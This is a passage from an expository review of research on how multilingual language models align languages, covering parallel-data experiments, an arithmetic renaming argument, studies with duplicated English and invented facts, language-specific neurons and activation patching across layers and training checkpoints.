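If accidental links help, deliberate ones should presumably help more. In *On the Role of Parallel Data in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Reid and Artetxe (2022) gave XLM-R some extra training on sentence pairs, hiding words in both halves so that the model could use one to fill in the other. Its average accuracy on the three-way task rose from 73.3% to 76.4% with human translations, and to 75.2% with translations from a system built only from XLM-R and some of its original unpaired text. About 60% of the gain therefore required no new human translations. The original text already contained useful information about how the languages correspond, which XLM-R had not fully used.

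Leino and Tiedemann tested whether deliberately including translation pairs improves alignment in a next-token model trained from scratch. They compared four models, including the Helsinki model described at the start, which had no pairs. In the other three, English–Finnish pairs made up 1%, 2% and 5% of their 200 billion training tokens, in 60 formats such as a request to translate followed by the answer. The researchers kept the balance of languages the same and drew 5% of every model's text from the collection of translated sentences, so that subject matter wouldn't differ.

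The four final models were very similar, and in each one the correlation between the two languages' hidden states peaked at about 0.7. The researchers also checked how well they could identify a sentence's language from each of the 132,096 neurons, the small units inside the layers. The table's last two rows show ratings of Finnish story continuations on the four-point scale described earlier.

| Share of text in pairs | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
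|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that barely distinguish the languages | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Neurons that tend to identify Finnish | 4,666 | 4,485 | 4,538 | 4,531 |
| Neurons that tend to identify English | 3,448 | 3,208 | 3,165 | 3,201 |
| Coherence after a story in Finnish | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Coherence after a story in English, with the Finnish vector added | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

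The 5% model has the highest score in the last row, but it also writes better continuations when the story is in Finnish. The gap between the two rows is nearly the same for the 0% model (0.58 points) and the 5% model (0.57). The 0% model has slightly more neurons specialised in one language, but this could be chance, since there is only one model per setting.

Paired text did seem to make a difference early on. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the gap in coherence was smallest for the 5% model and largest for the 0% model. Leino and Tiedemann conclude that parallel data may speed up alignment without raising its final level. They tested only one pair of languages, and their conclusion does not cover whether paired text helps a model recall facts across languages.

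### How close is "0%" to zero?

The 0% model had no deliberate pairs, but it had other links between the languages. All four models use one vocabulary for both languages, so the languages share names, numerals and many word pieces. Some shared tokens are misleading, such as "on", which means "is" in Finnish. Kallini and colleagues' results suggest that even misleading tokens can support transfer, at least between closely related languages.

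The web text probably also contains accidental translations. The PaLM study didn't include Finnish, but in the 44 languages it covered, the number of passages with translations closely tracked the amount of text. The 0% model's Finnish text fills about 20 million passages of 2,048 tokens. If one in a thousand contained a translated sentence, there would be about 20,000. The 1% model had roughly a million passages' worth of deliberate translation pairs and ended up no better aligned. Perhaps a few links between languages are enough given sufficient training, and more links only speed up alignment. This would fit Doshi and colleagues' results with artificial languages, where the model needed more text to align the languages when there were fewer mixed phrases.

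The 5% drawn from the translated collection comes to 10 billion tokens, but the whole collection has only about 4.5 billion. Unless the researchers kept only one side of each pair, the 0% model probably trained on both halves of most pairs. Even when the halves appear in separate passages, they make the subject matter unusually similar across languages, as the two copies of the New Testament do. All four models had this advantage, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it might make the 0% model better aligned than ordinary web text would.

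The Helsinki experiment therefore shows that deliberately added pairs add little to the links already in the data, but it can't show whether the model needed those links. A stricter test would rename every token in the Finnish corpus, so that even an English quotation or translation on a Finnish page would share no tokens with the English corpus. Kallini and colleagues' models with no shared tokens come close to this test. They transferred poorly, but they had only 85 million parameters outside their embeddings, compared with 1.3 billion in the Helsinki models.

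## When does one model merge two languages, and when does it keep them apart?

Nobody can filter every link between languages out of web text, so some researchers use artificial languages. In two such studies, a small model learned two languages at once, and whether it merged them depended on the training data. Riemenschneider and Frank used languages with no tokens in common and varied the relations that both languages expressed. A team at Google DeepMind used the same names of people and places in both languages and varied which facts appeared in each.

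### Renaming numbers without breaking the sums

The tiny arithmetic model described at the start reads problems such as "add 5 108 =". The answer to this one is 0 because the arithmetic is modulo 113, so numbers run from 0 to 112 and then wrap around, like hours on a clock. Riemenschneider and Frank trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using the same pairs in both languages, and tested it on the rest.

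Suppose someone who can read neither language tries to match their number words by comparing the sums. There are many ways to rename the numbers of one language that keep every sum true, so the sums can't show which match is right. Let σ rename the numbers being added and τ rename the answers. The two can differ because the model uses separate parameters for reading a number and for producing one. Every sum stays true if

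τ(a + b) = σ(a) + σ(b) for all a and b

Setting b to 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0). Putting that back into the first equation gives

σ(a + b) + σ(0) = σ(a) + σ(b)

Now let g(x) = σ(x) − σ(0). Subtracting 2σ(0) from both sides leaves g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). So g(2) is twice g(1), g(3) is three times g(1), and so on, which means that g just multiplies each number by some constant k. Writing δ for σ(0), we get

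σ(x) = kx + δ and τ(x) = kx + 2δ

The constant k can't be 0, since every number would then get the same name, but it can take any of the other 112 values. The offset δ can take any of the 113 values. That makes 112 × 113 = 12,656 renamings, including the one that changes nothing.

Modulo 5, for example, doubling every number (k = 2, δ = 0) renames 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as 0, 2, 4, 1, 3.

| Before | After doubling | Still true? |
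|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| 4 + 4 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 1 | Yes |
| 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = 4 | Yes |
| The larger of 1 and 3 is 3 | The larger of 2 and 1 is 1 | No |

"Take the larger" allows only the renaming that changes nothing. The larger of a and a is a, so σ and τ must be the same. They must also keep the numbers in order, which is possible only if every number stays in place.

Subtraction rules out fewer renamings. The offset δ cancels, because (ka + δ) − (kb + δ) = k(a − b), so the answers follow τ(x) = kx. Zero always keeps its name as an answer, because a − a = 0 for every a, but the other answers can still swap names.

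A number is identifiable if every renaming that keeps the data true leaves it unchanged. No number is identifiable under addition, because each can be renamed while keeping the data true. "Dog" and "cat" in the distance tables were not identifiable for the same reason, since they could be swapped. Riemenschneider and Frank proposed that relations in a shared world help a model align two languages by ruling out other possible matches. On this view, a model that learns only addition should leave the numbers unaligned, one that learns subtraction should align zero, and one that also learns "take the larger" should align them all.

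### What the arithmetic models learned

The experiment covered five sets of tasks, with 20 models trained on each. In the table, "readable" is how often the other language's number tokens decode an answer correctly. Guessing would score 0.9%.

| Tasks | Renamings | Identifiable answers | Subspace overlap | Cosine for the same number | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | None | 0.944 | 0.015 | 1.1% |
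| Addition, taught twice | 12,656 | None | 0.928 | 0.003 | 1.2% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | Zero | 0.889 | −0.008 | 1.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | Zero | 0.855 | 0.039 | 1.2% |
| Addition and "take the larger" | 1 | All | 0.924 | 0.843 | 12.5% |

The two languages share a subspace in every row, but their numbers are broadly aligned only in the last row. In the second row, the model learned addition under two symbols. This gave it more examples and a second task but no new relation, and it had almost no effect.

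The averages don't show that zero differed from the other numbers in the models trained only on subtraction. Zero had a cosine of 0.907 and was readable 77.5% of the time, while the other numbers averaged −0.016 and 1.1%.

In another test, Riemenschneider and Frank changed the model instead of the tasks. They made each language use the same vector for reading a number as for producing it, while the two languages still shared nothing. This forces σ and τ to be the same, so δ = 2δ and δ must be 0. Zero should therefore become identifiable even when the model learns only addition. In these models, zero was readable 85.6% of the time and the other numbers 1.3%. This strongly supports the hypothesis, because the algebra predicted which number would align and the training data hadn't changed.

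The same pattern appeared in cross-lingual transfer. A small classifier learned in one language to tell whether the answer to a problem was 0, and was then tested in the other language. A separate test did the same for the answer 1. The rest of the model stayed frozen in both tests, and guessing would score 50%.

| Tasks in the original training | Is the answer 0? | Is the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|
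| Addition | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Addition, taught twice | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Subtraction | 84.3% | 50.2% |
| Addition and subtraction | 85.7% | 50.5% |
| Addition and "take the larger" | 75.9% | 73.5% |

But identifiability does not guarantee alignment. Of the 20 models trained only on subtraction, 11 matched zero to zero in both directions, while the other nine did so in only one. In the direction that failed, the mistranslation was usually consistent, with a model matching zero to the same wrong number about 95% of the time.

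The result for "take the larger" has another possible explanation. To compare two numbers, a model has to represent their size, and both languages might use the same direction for size because they share the same layers. That could raise the cosines even if ruled-out renamings played no role. A shared size direction can't explain why subtraction aligned only zero, but it makes the last row weaker evidence than the results for zero. Riemenschneider and Frank also didn't train models on "take the larger" alone, though that operation should be enough to make every number identifiable.

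### Two copies of English

English contains far more relations than modular arithmetic does. Swapping "dog" and "Tuesday" throughout a large body of text would presumably be noticeable, so most common words should be identifiable from how they are used. If that were enough for alignment, a model trained on two copies of English with different tokens should match them easily.

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small next-token models on books, using one set of tokens for some passages and a duplicate set for the rest. When each set made up half of the text, the average cosine between a token's vector and its duplicate's was 0.02. The model predicted each half only as well as a single-language model would if trained on 89% of that half alone.

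When one copy made up 90% of the text, the cosine rose to 0.28, and the model predicted the rarer copy as well as a single-language model trained on twice as much text. A dominant language therefore seems to draw the rarer one toward it, which might have helped the Helsinki model, with its 80/20 split. However, Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that an uneven split improved alignment between English and French, although it did help the model predict the rarer language.

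Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, ran a similar experiment with models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and controlled how often each fact appeared in each copy of English. They then fitted

accuracy in copy A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

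where N_A and N_B are the number of times the fact appeared in each copy. The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much one appearance in copy B is worth when the question is in copy A. It would be 100% if the copies shared everything.

The average over both directions was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger, which is effectively zero. A linear map could largely align the two copies' embeddings, but without it, the embeddings of matching tokens didn't correspond.

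The researchers then forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of their embeddings. Sharing 20% of the dimensions raised the score to 8.6%, and sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings but were free to change, the score was 78.6%. The model therefore used a match between tokens when the researchers built one in, but it didn't learn one by itself, and training partly undid the match when the embeddings were free to change. Gaber and colleagues trained only one model per setting, but these differences are far larger than the noise they measured.

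So identifiability can at most make it possible to find the right match. The model can predict both copies well without finding it, because next-token training doesn't directly penalise storing the same knowledge twice. Something else must have favoured merging in the arithmetic models. They went through their training set 50,000 times with a strong penalty on large parameters, which might favour a shared solution much more than a few passes over web text would.

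### Facts about invented people

In the Google DeepMind study *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues examined when a fact learned in one language becomes available in another. They invented people and gave each a city, a birth year and a death year. Their two "languages" are sets of sentence templates filled with random tokens, usually with five templates per language for each kind of fact. The names, cities and years are the same in both languages, so "Luke Dunn" and "Edmonton" need no translation.

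A parallel fact appears in both languages' templates. Every other fact appears in only one language, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete it in the other. They trained many models, mostly with about two million parameters. The models were right more than 99% of the time on an unseen template in the language where the fact appeared, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

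To see what separated the good models from the bad ones, Blum and colleagues defined a language unification score:

U = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here X and Y are the model's hidden states for sentences that express the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity. If two sentences about Luke Dunn's birthplace have a cosine of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 across languages, the score for that fact is 0.5. A score near 1 means changing the language affects the hidden states no more than changing the template does. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it hasn't learned to distinguish anything, so the score is useful only once a model has learned some facts.

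The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages, partly because adding parallel facts raised both. But the score also worked about as well as a small test set of cross-lingual questions for choosing the best of many training runs.

Only the models that failed went through an early phase of training in which they represented sentences in the same language more similarly than sentences about the same fact.

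### Why would a model separate languages early?

Blum and colleagues think that whether a model merges two languages depends on two properties of the data. The first is informativeness, which is how much knowing the language helps the model predict the answer. Early in training, before the model has learned who was born where, it can reduce its errors by learning which cities are common. Suppose there are only two cities, and Bern accounts for 70% of births in one language and 30% in the other. If the languages are equally common and the model can't tell which one it is reading, both cities are equally likely, and the uncertainty is one bit. If it can tell, the uncertainty falls to 0.88 bits. The difference of 0.12 bits is the mutual information between language and city. It would be 0 if Bern were equally common in both languages.

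The second property is extractability, which is how easily the model can identify the language of its input. Greek is easy to identify because it has its own script, while Italian and Spanish are easier to confuse with each other.

If a language is both informative and easy to recognise, the model should learn to distinguish it before it learns the facts. The researchers draw on a 2019 theory by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli that networks first learn the distinctions that explain the most variation in the data. For example, they learn to tell plants from animals before they learn to tell birds from fish. Once the model has memorised where each person was born, the language no longer helps it predict the city. But by then the model already represents the two languages separately, and it continues to do so.

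To test informativeness, the researchers started from data with few parallel facts and added new people. In one version, the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages. In the other, they added the same facts to whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. Accuracy across languages was consistently worst in the second version, and evening out the frequencies improved it even with no parallel facts. This is good evidence for the explanation because the two versions contained the same facts and differed only in how those facts were split between the languages.

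One model recalled years, but not cities, perfectly across languages. This also fits, because the researchers randomly drew cities from a set of 100 but years from a set of only 20 or 30. Spreading the same number of facts over more values makes chance differences between the languages proportionally larger.

To test extractability, they replaced the word-level tokenizer with a character-level one. In one version both languages were in lower case, and in another the second language's templates were in capitals, which made it easier to recognise. Accuracy across languages was higher when both were in lower case. But the capitals also removed the letters that the two sets of templates had shared, so the lower-case models may have done better because they had more anchors. This experiment can't separate the effect of extractability from the effect of anchors.

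The shared names are a more serious limitation. Luke Dunn's name is the same in both languages, so the model only has to learn that two templates express the same question. It never has to learn that "Lontoo" is the Finnish name for London, let alone that "koira" means "dog". Blum and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

Neither their study nor the arithmetic one has anything like natural grammar, words with several meanings, or words without an exact counterpart in the other language. The two studies can show that a particular property of the data is enough to merge or separate two languages in a small model, but not how much of a real vocabulary is identifiable from ordinary text, or how much of the alignment in a model such as the Helsinki one comes from relations rather than anchors.

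### What pushes a model toward merging?

If models merge languages to save space, as Wu and colleagues suggested, larger models should merge them less. Dufter and Schütze tested this by training a much larger BERT on the same text as their small one. The score for matching English with Fake English fell from 0.70 in the small model to 0.58 in the large one. When each language also had its own position vectors, the drop was larger, from 0.30 to 0.01.

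However, the larger model also used a different learning rate and had nearly memorised its tiny training text, so size may not explain the whole difference. In the version with no other changes, the larger model was worse only at matching words, and it matched sentences at least as well as the small model.

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied BLOOM, a multilingual next-token model. As training went on, the same neurons increasingly responded to the same concept in different languages. This pattern would fit the capacity explanation, but the researchers didn't vary the model's capacity to see whether that was the cause.

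Most of the newer evidence doesn't support a simple capacity explanation:

- Blum and colleagues found that making their models ten times smaller or larger had little effect, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on two copies of English shared no more knowledge than the smaller one.
- *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports that larger models transfer knowledge between languages better than smaller ones in the same family, though the gains shrink as models grow.
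- *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images. The larger model aligned languages better in its intermediate layers. Adding more languages and scripts weakened alignment, although it should have put more pressure on the model's capacity.

In one exception, Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on ten equally common copies of English instead of two. It predicted each copy as well as a single-language model trained on 1.7 times as much text as that copy contained. The researchers suggest that ten copies were too many for the model to store separately.

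Even if limited capacity makes merging worthwhile, training may not find the merged solution. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models that started with the same embeddings for every copy of a language learned almost as efficiently as a model with only one copy. Models that started with random embeddings plateaued because of limited capacity, even though a solution that needed less capacity existed.

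The evidence for shared parameters is stronger, since Wu and colleagues' models transferred poorly when most layers were separate for each language. But many of the arithmetic models and the models of duplicated English failed to align their two languages even though the languages shared every layer. Sharing layers therefore seems necessary for transfer but isn't enough for alignment.

The learning-order explanation has only indirect support so far. Blum and colleagues changed properties of the data that should make a model learn to tell the languages apart early, but they didn't change the learning order while keeping the data the same. Schäfer and colleagues changed when each language appeared. They trained a model on a mix of 90% one copy of English and 10% the other, then reversed the proportions halfway through. Compared with an even mix throughout, this improved predictions in the second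 copy and barely affected the first. The same schedule didn't help with English and French. Their experiment also tests the order in which languages appear, rather than the order in which a model learns to recognise languages and facts.

### Why do parallel facts matter so much in one study and parallel text so little in another?

In Blum and colleagues' study, a model with 30% parallel facts eventually reached perfect accuracy across languages, while one with 8% did not. Leino and Tiedemann found that adding translated pairs made almost no difference to the final alignment of English and Finnish. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies added different material to different data and measured different outcomes.

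A parallel fact in the DeepMind study makes the same answer appear in both languages, so the language becomes less useful for predicting the answer. It doesn't put a sentence next to its translation, as the Helsinki pairs do. Those pairs probably did much less to weaken the link between language and answer, because Finnish web pages still mention Finnish towns far more often than English pages do, even when 5% of the training text consists of translated pairs.

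The Helsinki data also contained so many other links that extra pairs may have added little. The templates in the DeepMind study shared no words, so the only direct links were the names, cities and years.

The amount of training may matter too. The Helsinki models differed early on and later converged, but training the DeepMind models for ten times as long didn't improve their accuracy across languages. The DeepMind models had already memorised their facts, so they had little left to gain from merging the languages. The Helsinki models still had plenty of text to learn to predict, and representing the two languages similarly might have helped them do that.

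The most important difference is probably in what the studies measured. None of the Helsinki tests checked whether a model could answer in English about something it had read only in Finnish. A model could represent "She was born in Turku" and its translation similarly and still fail to recall in English where a particular person was born.

Gaber and colleagues have some evidence that a model can align the hidden states of two languages without sharing facts between them. When they trained a model on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language helped it answer a question only 0.9% as much as seeing the fact in the question's language. They then added a training objective meant to pull the hidden states of matching English and Arabic passages together. The best result was 2.5%, which is within the noise. They didn't report how well the passages ended up aligned, so this evidence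 isn't conclusive.

Names may also explain part of the gap between the DeepMind models and real language pairs. In the DeepMind study, each name was the same token in both languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model that was trained further on Persian, which has a different script. When the researchers removed every mention of a fact's subject from the Persian text, they found very little transfer of the fact from English.

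## Where in the model and when in training do languages meet?

In most multilingual next-token models that researchers have examined, languages are furthest apart near the input and output and closest together in the middle layers. This is roughly as expected, since the model has to handle a particular language's tokens only at its two ends. The Helsinki model's English and Finnish sentences also overlapped in its middle layers.

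Researchers often describe multilingual processing as three stages, in which the model maps the input language into a shared space, processes the meaning there, and maps the result into the output language. The stages have no sharp boundaries, and researchers locate them with methods that measure quite different things.

### Finding translations at each layer

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on 35 languages (1,190 ordered pairs). At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence and checked whether the closest of 997 sentences in the other language was its translation. Both models matched translations most accurately in the middle layers, but even there the average accuracy across all pairs was below 50%, and languages with little training text scored less than half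 that average. The shared middle stage is therefore much better established for languages like French than for languages like Swahili.

The main problem with raw cosine similarity is that hidden states crowd into a narrow region, which gives even unrelated sentences high scores. Retrieval avoids this problem because it depends only on which sentence is closest. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 perpendicular to it. If the individual parts of two unrelated sentences are perpendicular, the sentences have a cosine of 0.9. If the individual parts of two translations have a cosine of 0.5, the translations have a cosine of 0.95. The scores are close, but the translation still ranks first.

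The layer at which languages meet also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 16-layer models on English and one other language, using 64,000-token tokenizers that covered different numbers of languages. A tokenizer that covers 419 languages has few tokens for German, so it splits German words into more pieces. With that tokenizer, English–German retrieval first reached 90% at layer 13. With tokenizers for 20, five and two languages, it reached 90% at layers 12, 11 and 10. Perhaps the model needs extra layers to put the pieces back together. In these models alignment kept rising until late in the network and fell only at the last layer, so it is only loosely accurate to say that languages meet in the middle layers.

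Meeting earlier didn't make the languages more useful to each other. Von Rad and colleagues measured how much adding English text helped or hurt a model's predictions in the other language, compared with a model trained on that language alone. The average effect varied by about half a percentage point between tokenizers, with no clear pattern. They trained only one model per setting, but the result was similar across all four language pairs.

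Liu and Niehues found a link between retrieval and transfer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to pick out details such as dates and places from spoken-style commands, using examples in five languages, and then tested them in other languages. A language's accuracy on this task correlated with its retrieval accuracy at the middle layer, at 0.56 for Llama 3 and 0.70 for Qwen 2.5. But both accuracies would probably be higher for languages with more training text, even if neither affected the other.

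Their next experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. During fine-tuning, they also trained a middle layer to give translations similar representations. The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning. Retrieval is averaged over layers, and the transfer scores are out of 100 and cover languages without fine-tuning data.

| Model and task | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, with alignment training | Transfer, ordinary | Transfer, with alignment training |
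|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, picking out details | 39.4% | 73.2% | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, picking out details | 20.9% | 20.5% | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3, translating from English | 55.3% | 84.5% | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, translating from English | 38.8% | 75.6% | 76.9 | 76.9 |

Qwen 2.5 got better at picking out details, but its average retrieval accuracy did not rise, though the average may hide changes at particular layers or in particular languages. In the translation experiment, its retrieval accuracy nearly doubled and transfer did not improve. Large changes in retrieval accuracy came with at most small changes in transfer.

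### Neurons that respond to one language

Another approach asks which neurons are active mainly in one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron is active in each language. They rescaled these rates to add up to 1, giving p_k for language k, and computed the entropy

H = − Σ_k p_k log p_k

A neuron that is active equally often in three languages scores 1.58 bits. One active for 60% of tokens in French but only 10% of tokens in English and in Chinese scores 1.06. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, provided they were active often enough in at least one language.

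In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this method selected about 23,000 neurons. About 7,000 were in the second layer, and each of the last four layers had over 1,000, but layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used a different selection method on three families of models and also found the neurons mostly in the first and last few layers.

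These neurons strongly affect which language a model writes. Kojima and colleagues set 2,000 of them to their typical values for a chosen language and let each model write without a prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM then produced the chosen language 93% of the time on average, up from 12%. The effect was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the figure rose from 15% to 36%.

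It is less clear that each neuron serves only one language. When Tang and colleagues switched off Llama 2's French neurons, the average grade of its French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 on a ten-point scale. Switching off the Spanish neurons instead lowered it almost as much, to 2.57.

In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. They measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well.

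| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | Rise in that language | Rise in the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 22% | 3–5% |
| French | 2.9% | 20% | 1–2% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% | 1,498% | 3–6% |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% | 83% | 14–18% |
| Arabic | 9.4% | 309% | 47–109% |
| Random | 10% | | 10–13%, all nine languages |

The Indonesian neurons are highly specific to Indonesian. The "Arabic" neurons are evidently important for other languages too, since switching off a slightly larger random set did far less damage.

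Tang and colleagues counted 836 English-specific neurons in the largest Llama 2, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that English also had the fewest in other models, probably because it dominates the training text and its features are spread more widely. Many neurons that matter for English may also be active in other languages, and a count of English-specific neurons would miss them.

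Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether adjusting these neurons improves transfer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English tasks, then either set another language's neurons to their typical values or fine-tuned only those neurons. Neither method consistently improved performance in that language, which suggests that these neurons are not the key to multilingual ability.

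They also concluded that switching the neurons off does little harm to task performance, but their results are mixed. With neurons chosen by Tang and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1's accuracy on the three-way sentence task fell by only about one point, but its share of exactly correct answers to questions fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. With neurons chosen by another method, that share barely changed. The two methods picked largely different neurons, so which neurons count as a model's "Hindi neurons" depends on the method used to find them.

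*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that some neurons move hidden states between language-specific spaces and a shared one. Most of the neurons that move states toward an output language were language-specific, unlike most of those that move states into the shared space. This suggests that models use some of the same neurons across languages to move into the shared space, but rely more on language-specific neurons to produce output.

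Neuron counts can't show that the middle layers represent meaning in the same way across languages. A neuron that is active equally often in English and Finnish could respond to dogs in one and houses in the other.

### Changing the concept but not the language

Activation patching can test whether a model can use a representation from another language. In the Dumas and colleagues experiment described at the start, the patch changed the output language at earlier layers than the word being translated. At the last position of the prompt, Llama 2 therefore determines the output language before the concept arrives from the word to be translated. Dumas and colleagues mention that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recall facts, so the order depends on the task.

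This result has two possible explanations. The model might represent "book" in a way that doesn't depend on the language. Or it might have a separate German version of "book", together with a separate route for translating from German into each other language. Dumas and colleagues designed another patch to tell these apart, which works as follows:

1. Llama 2 reads five German words with their Italian translations, followed by "Buch", the German for "book". The researchers save the hidden states at the last token of "Buch".
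2. It reads a second prompt, with five French words and their Chinese translations, followed by "citron", the French for "lemon", and a cue for the Chinese word.
3. During this second run, the researchers overwrite the hidden states at the last token of "citron" with those saved from "Buch", from a chosen layer up to the last.
4. When later positions look back at the word to be translated, they now get the states from "Buch". The rest of the prompt still calls for Chinese.
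5. The model gives a high probability to the Chinese for "book".

This worked when the overwriting began at layer 15 or earlier. When it began later, the model still answered "lemon" because the final position already contained the concept.

The first prompt asked for Italian, but the output stayed in Chinese, so the saved states carried "book" without forcing the output language to change. This is informative because a patch that changed both the meaning and the language could have just copied over a finished Italian answer.

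A direct German-to-Chinese route would give the same result, so the researchers also averaged the saved states over five prompts. The prompts asked for the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and five different output languages. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ. The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ_i (z_C + z_ℓi) = z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_ℓi

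Averaging keeps the concept part at full strength and blends the language parts. If the model had an unrelated vector for "book" in each language, the average would contain only a fifth of each, and a route that relies on the German vector should work less well. In the experiment, averaging across languages raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't, so the benefit came from mixing languages rather than from averaging itself.

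This is good but not conclusive evidence for a shared representation. Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the average included states from the word the model was supposed to produce. Several language-specific routes could also, in principle, each pick up a weak signal that points to the same answer.

A shared representation is the simpler explanation, and it has some further support. The benefit of averaging also appeared in five other models, including Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23, which was designed to be multilingual. When Dumas and colleagues put the averaged states into a prompt for a dictionary definition, Llama 2 wrote definitions about as good as when the prompt contained the word itself. These experiments used simple words, mostly for things one can picture. They didn't test words that have no counterpart in many languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being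 alone in the woods.

### The same test during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test on 26 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about four trillion tokens. They used 256 pairs of nouns and required the whole translated word to be right, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. They also left both languages of the target prompt out of the average, which removes the problem with Chinese in the earlier experiment.

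Shared representations appeared early. At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, the model translated a concept at least as well from the averaged states as from the word itself. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of training.

Körner and colleagues also tested whether a model learns concepts in English first and connects other languages to them later. They took states from prompts in which the model merely copied English words. At early checkpoints, these states worked better than the multilingual average when the output was English, but no better when it was Chinese or Russian. If an English-only stage came first, it was short or had ended before the first checkpoint.

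EuroLLM's training data included deliberate translations, mostly to or from English, so this doesn't show that alignment would arise as early without them. OLMo-2 is a more relevant case because its training corpus is English and probably contains some foreign text by accident. The multilingual average worked there too, but its success grew over training, and it generally did worse than states from copied English words. Körner and colleagues suggest that alignment comes later in this model because other languages appear only occasionally in its training data.

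How well a language connects to the shared representation seems to depend on how much of the training data is in that language. For the first 90% of training, EuroLLM's text was half English, 3–4% Chinese and 2–3% Russian. Patching improved translation most into English, less into Chinese and least into Russian. Three output languages are too few to separate the effect of data from other differences, such as Russian's many word endings. The errors in Russian were more often the right word in the wrong grammatical form.

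The input language mattered much less with patching than without it. The three-stage picture predicts this, because a patch in the middle layers lets the model skip mapping Estonian or Finnish into the shared space. Rarer words did worse with patching, which suggests that the model aligns them less well.

Native speakers then reviewed the outputs and found that some of the apparent improvements were changes in behaviour, not necessarily in translation ability. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model could answer "avocado", which was wrong according to the answer key, and with patching it answered "attorney". The two meanings share a word in French but not in most other languages, so averaging keeps the meaning that the languages have in common. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" into English unchanged without patching, but gave "tower"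 with it.

This also affects how to read Dumas and colleagues' result, although they accepted several translations of each word, which should reduce the problem. Some of the gain from averaging may still come from choosing between an ambiguous word's meanings rather than from representing the concept more clearly. Even then, the languages would have to share something that survives averaging.

In the manual check, near misses such as "dress" for "skirt" were also more common than completely wrong answers. In the last tenth of training, exact translations became more common while synonyms stayed about level. EuroLLM's developers added translations between many more language pairs at that point, but they also switched to higher-quality text, so the cause is uncertain.

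### An earlier stage, and a sudden drop

EuroLLM's first checkpoint may come too late to show a stage when languages are still separate. Riemenschneider and Frank studied BLOOM by training a classifier to identify a text's language from a single hidden state. After 1,000 training steps of the 560-million-parameter model, the classifier did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and recovered by the last layer. The dip in the middle layers fits the three-stage picture, but the low accuracy at the first layer doesn't.

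They also looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. For each of 200 concepts in each language, they found the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. By late in training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. The overlap was mainly in layers 10 to 17. The earliest layers also had many concept neurons, but few were shared between languages, presumably because the neurons there respond to particular word pieces.

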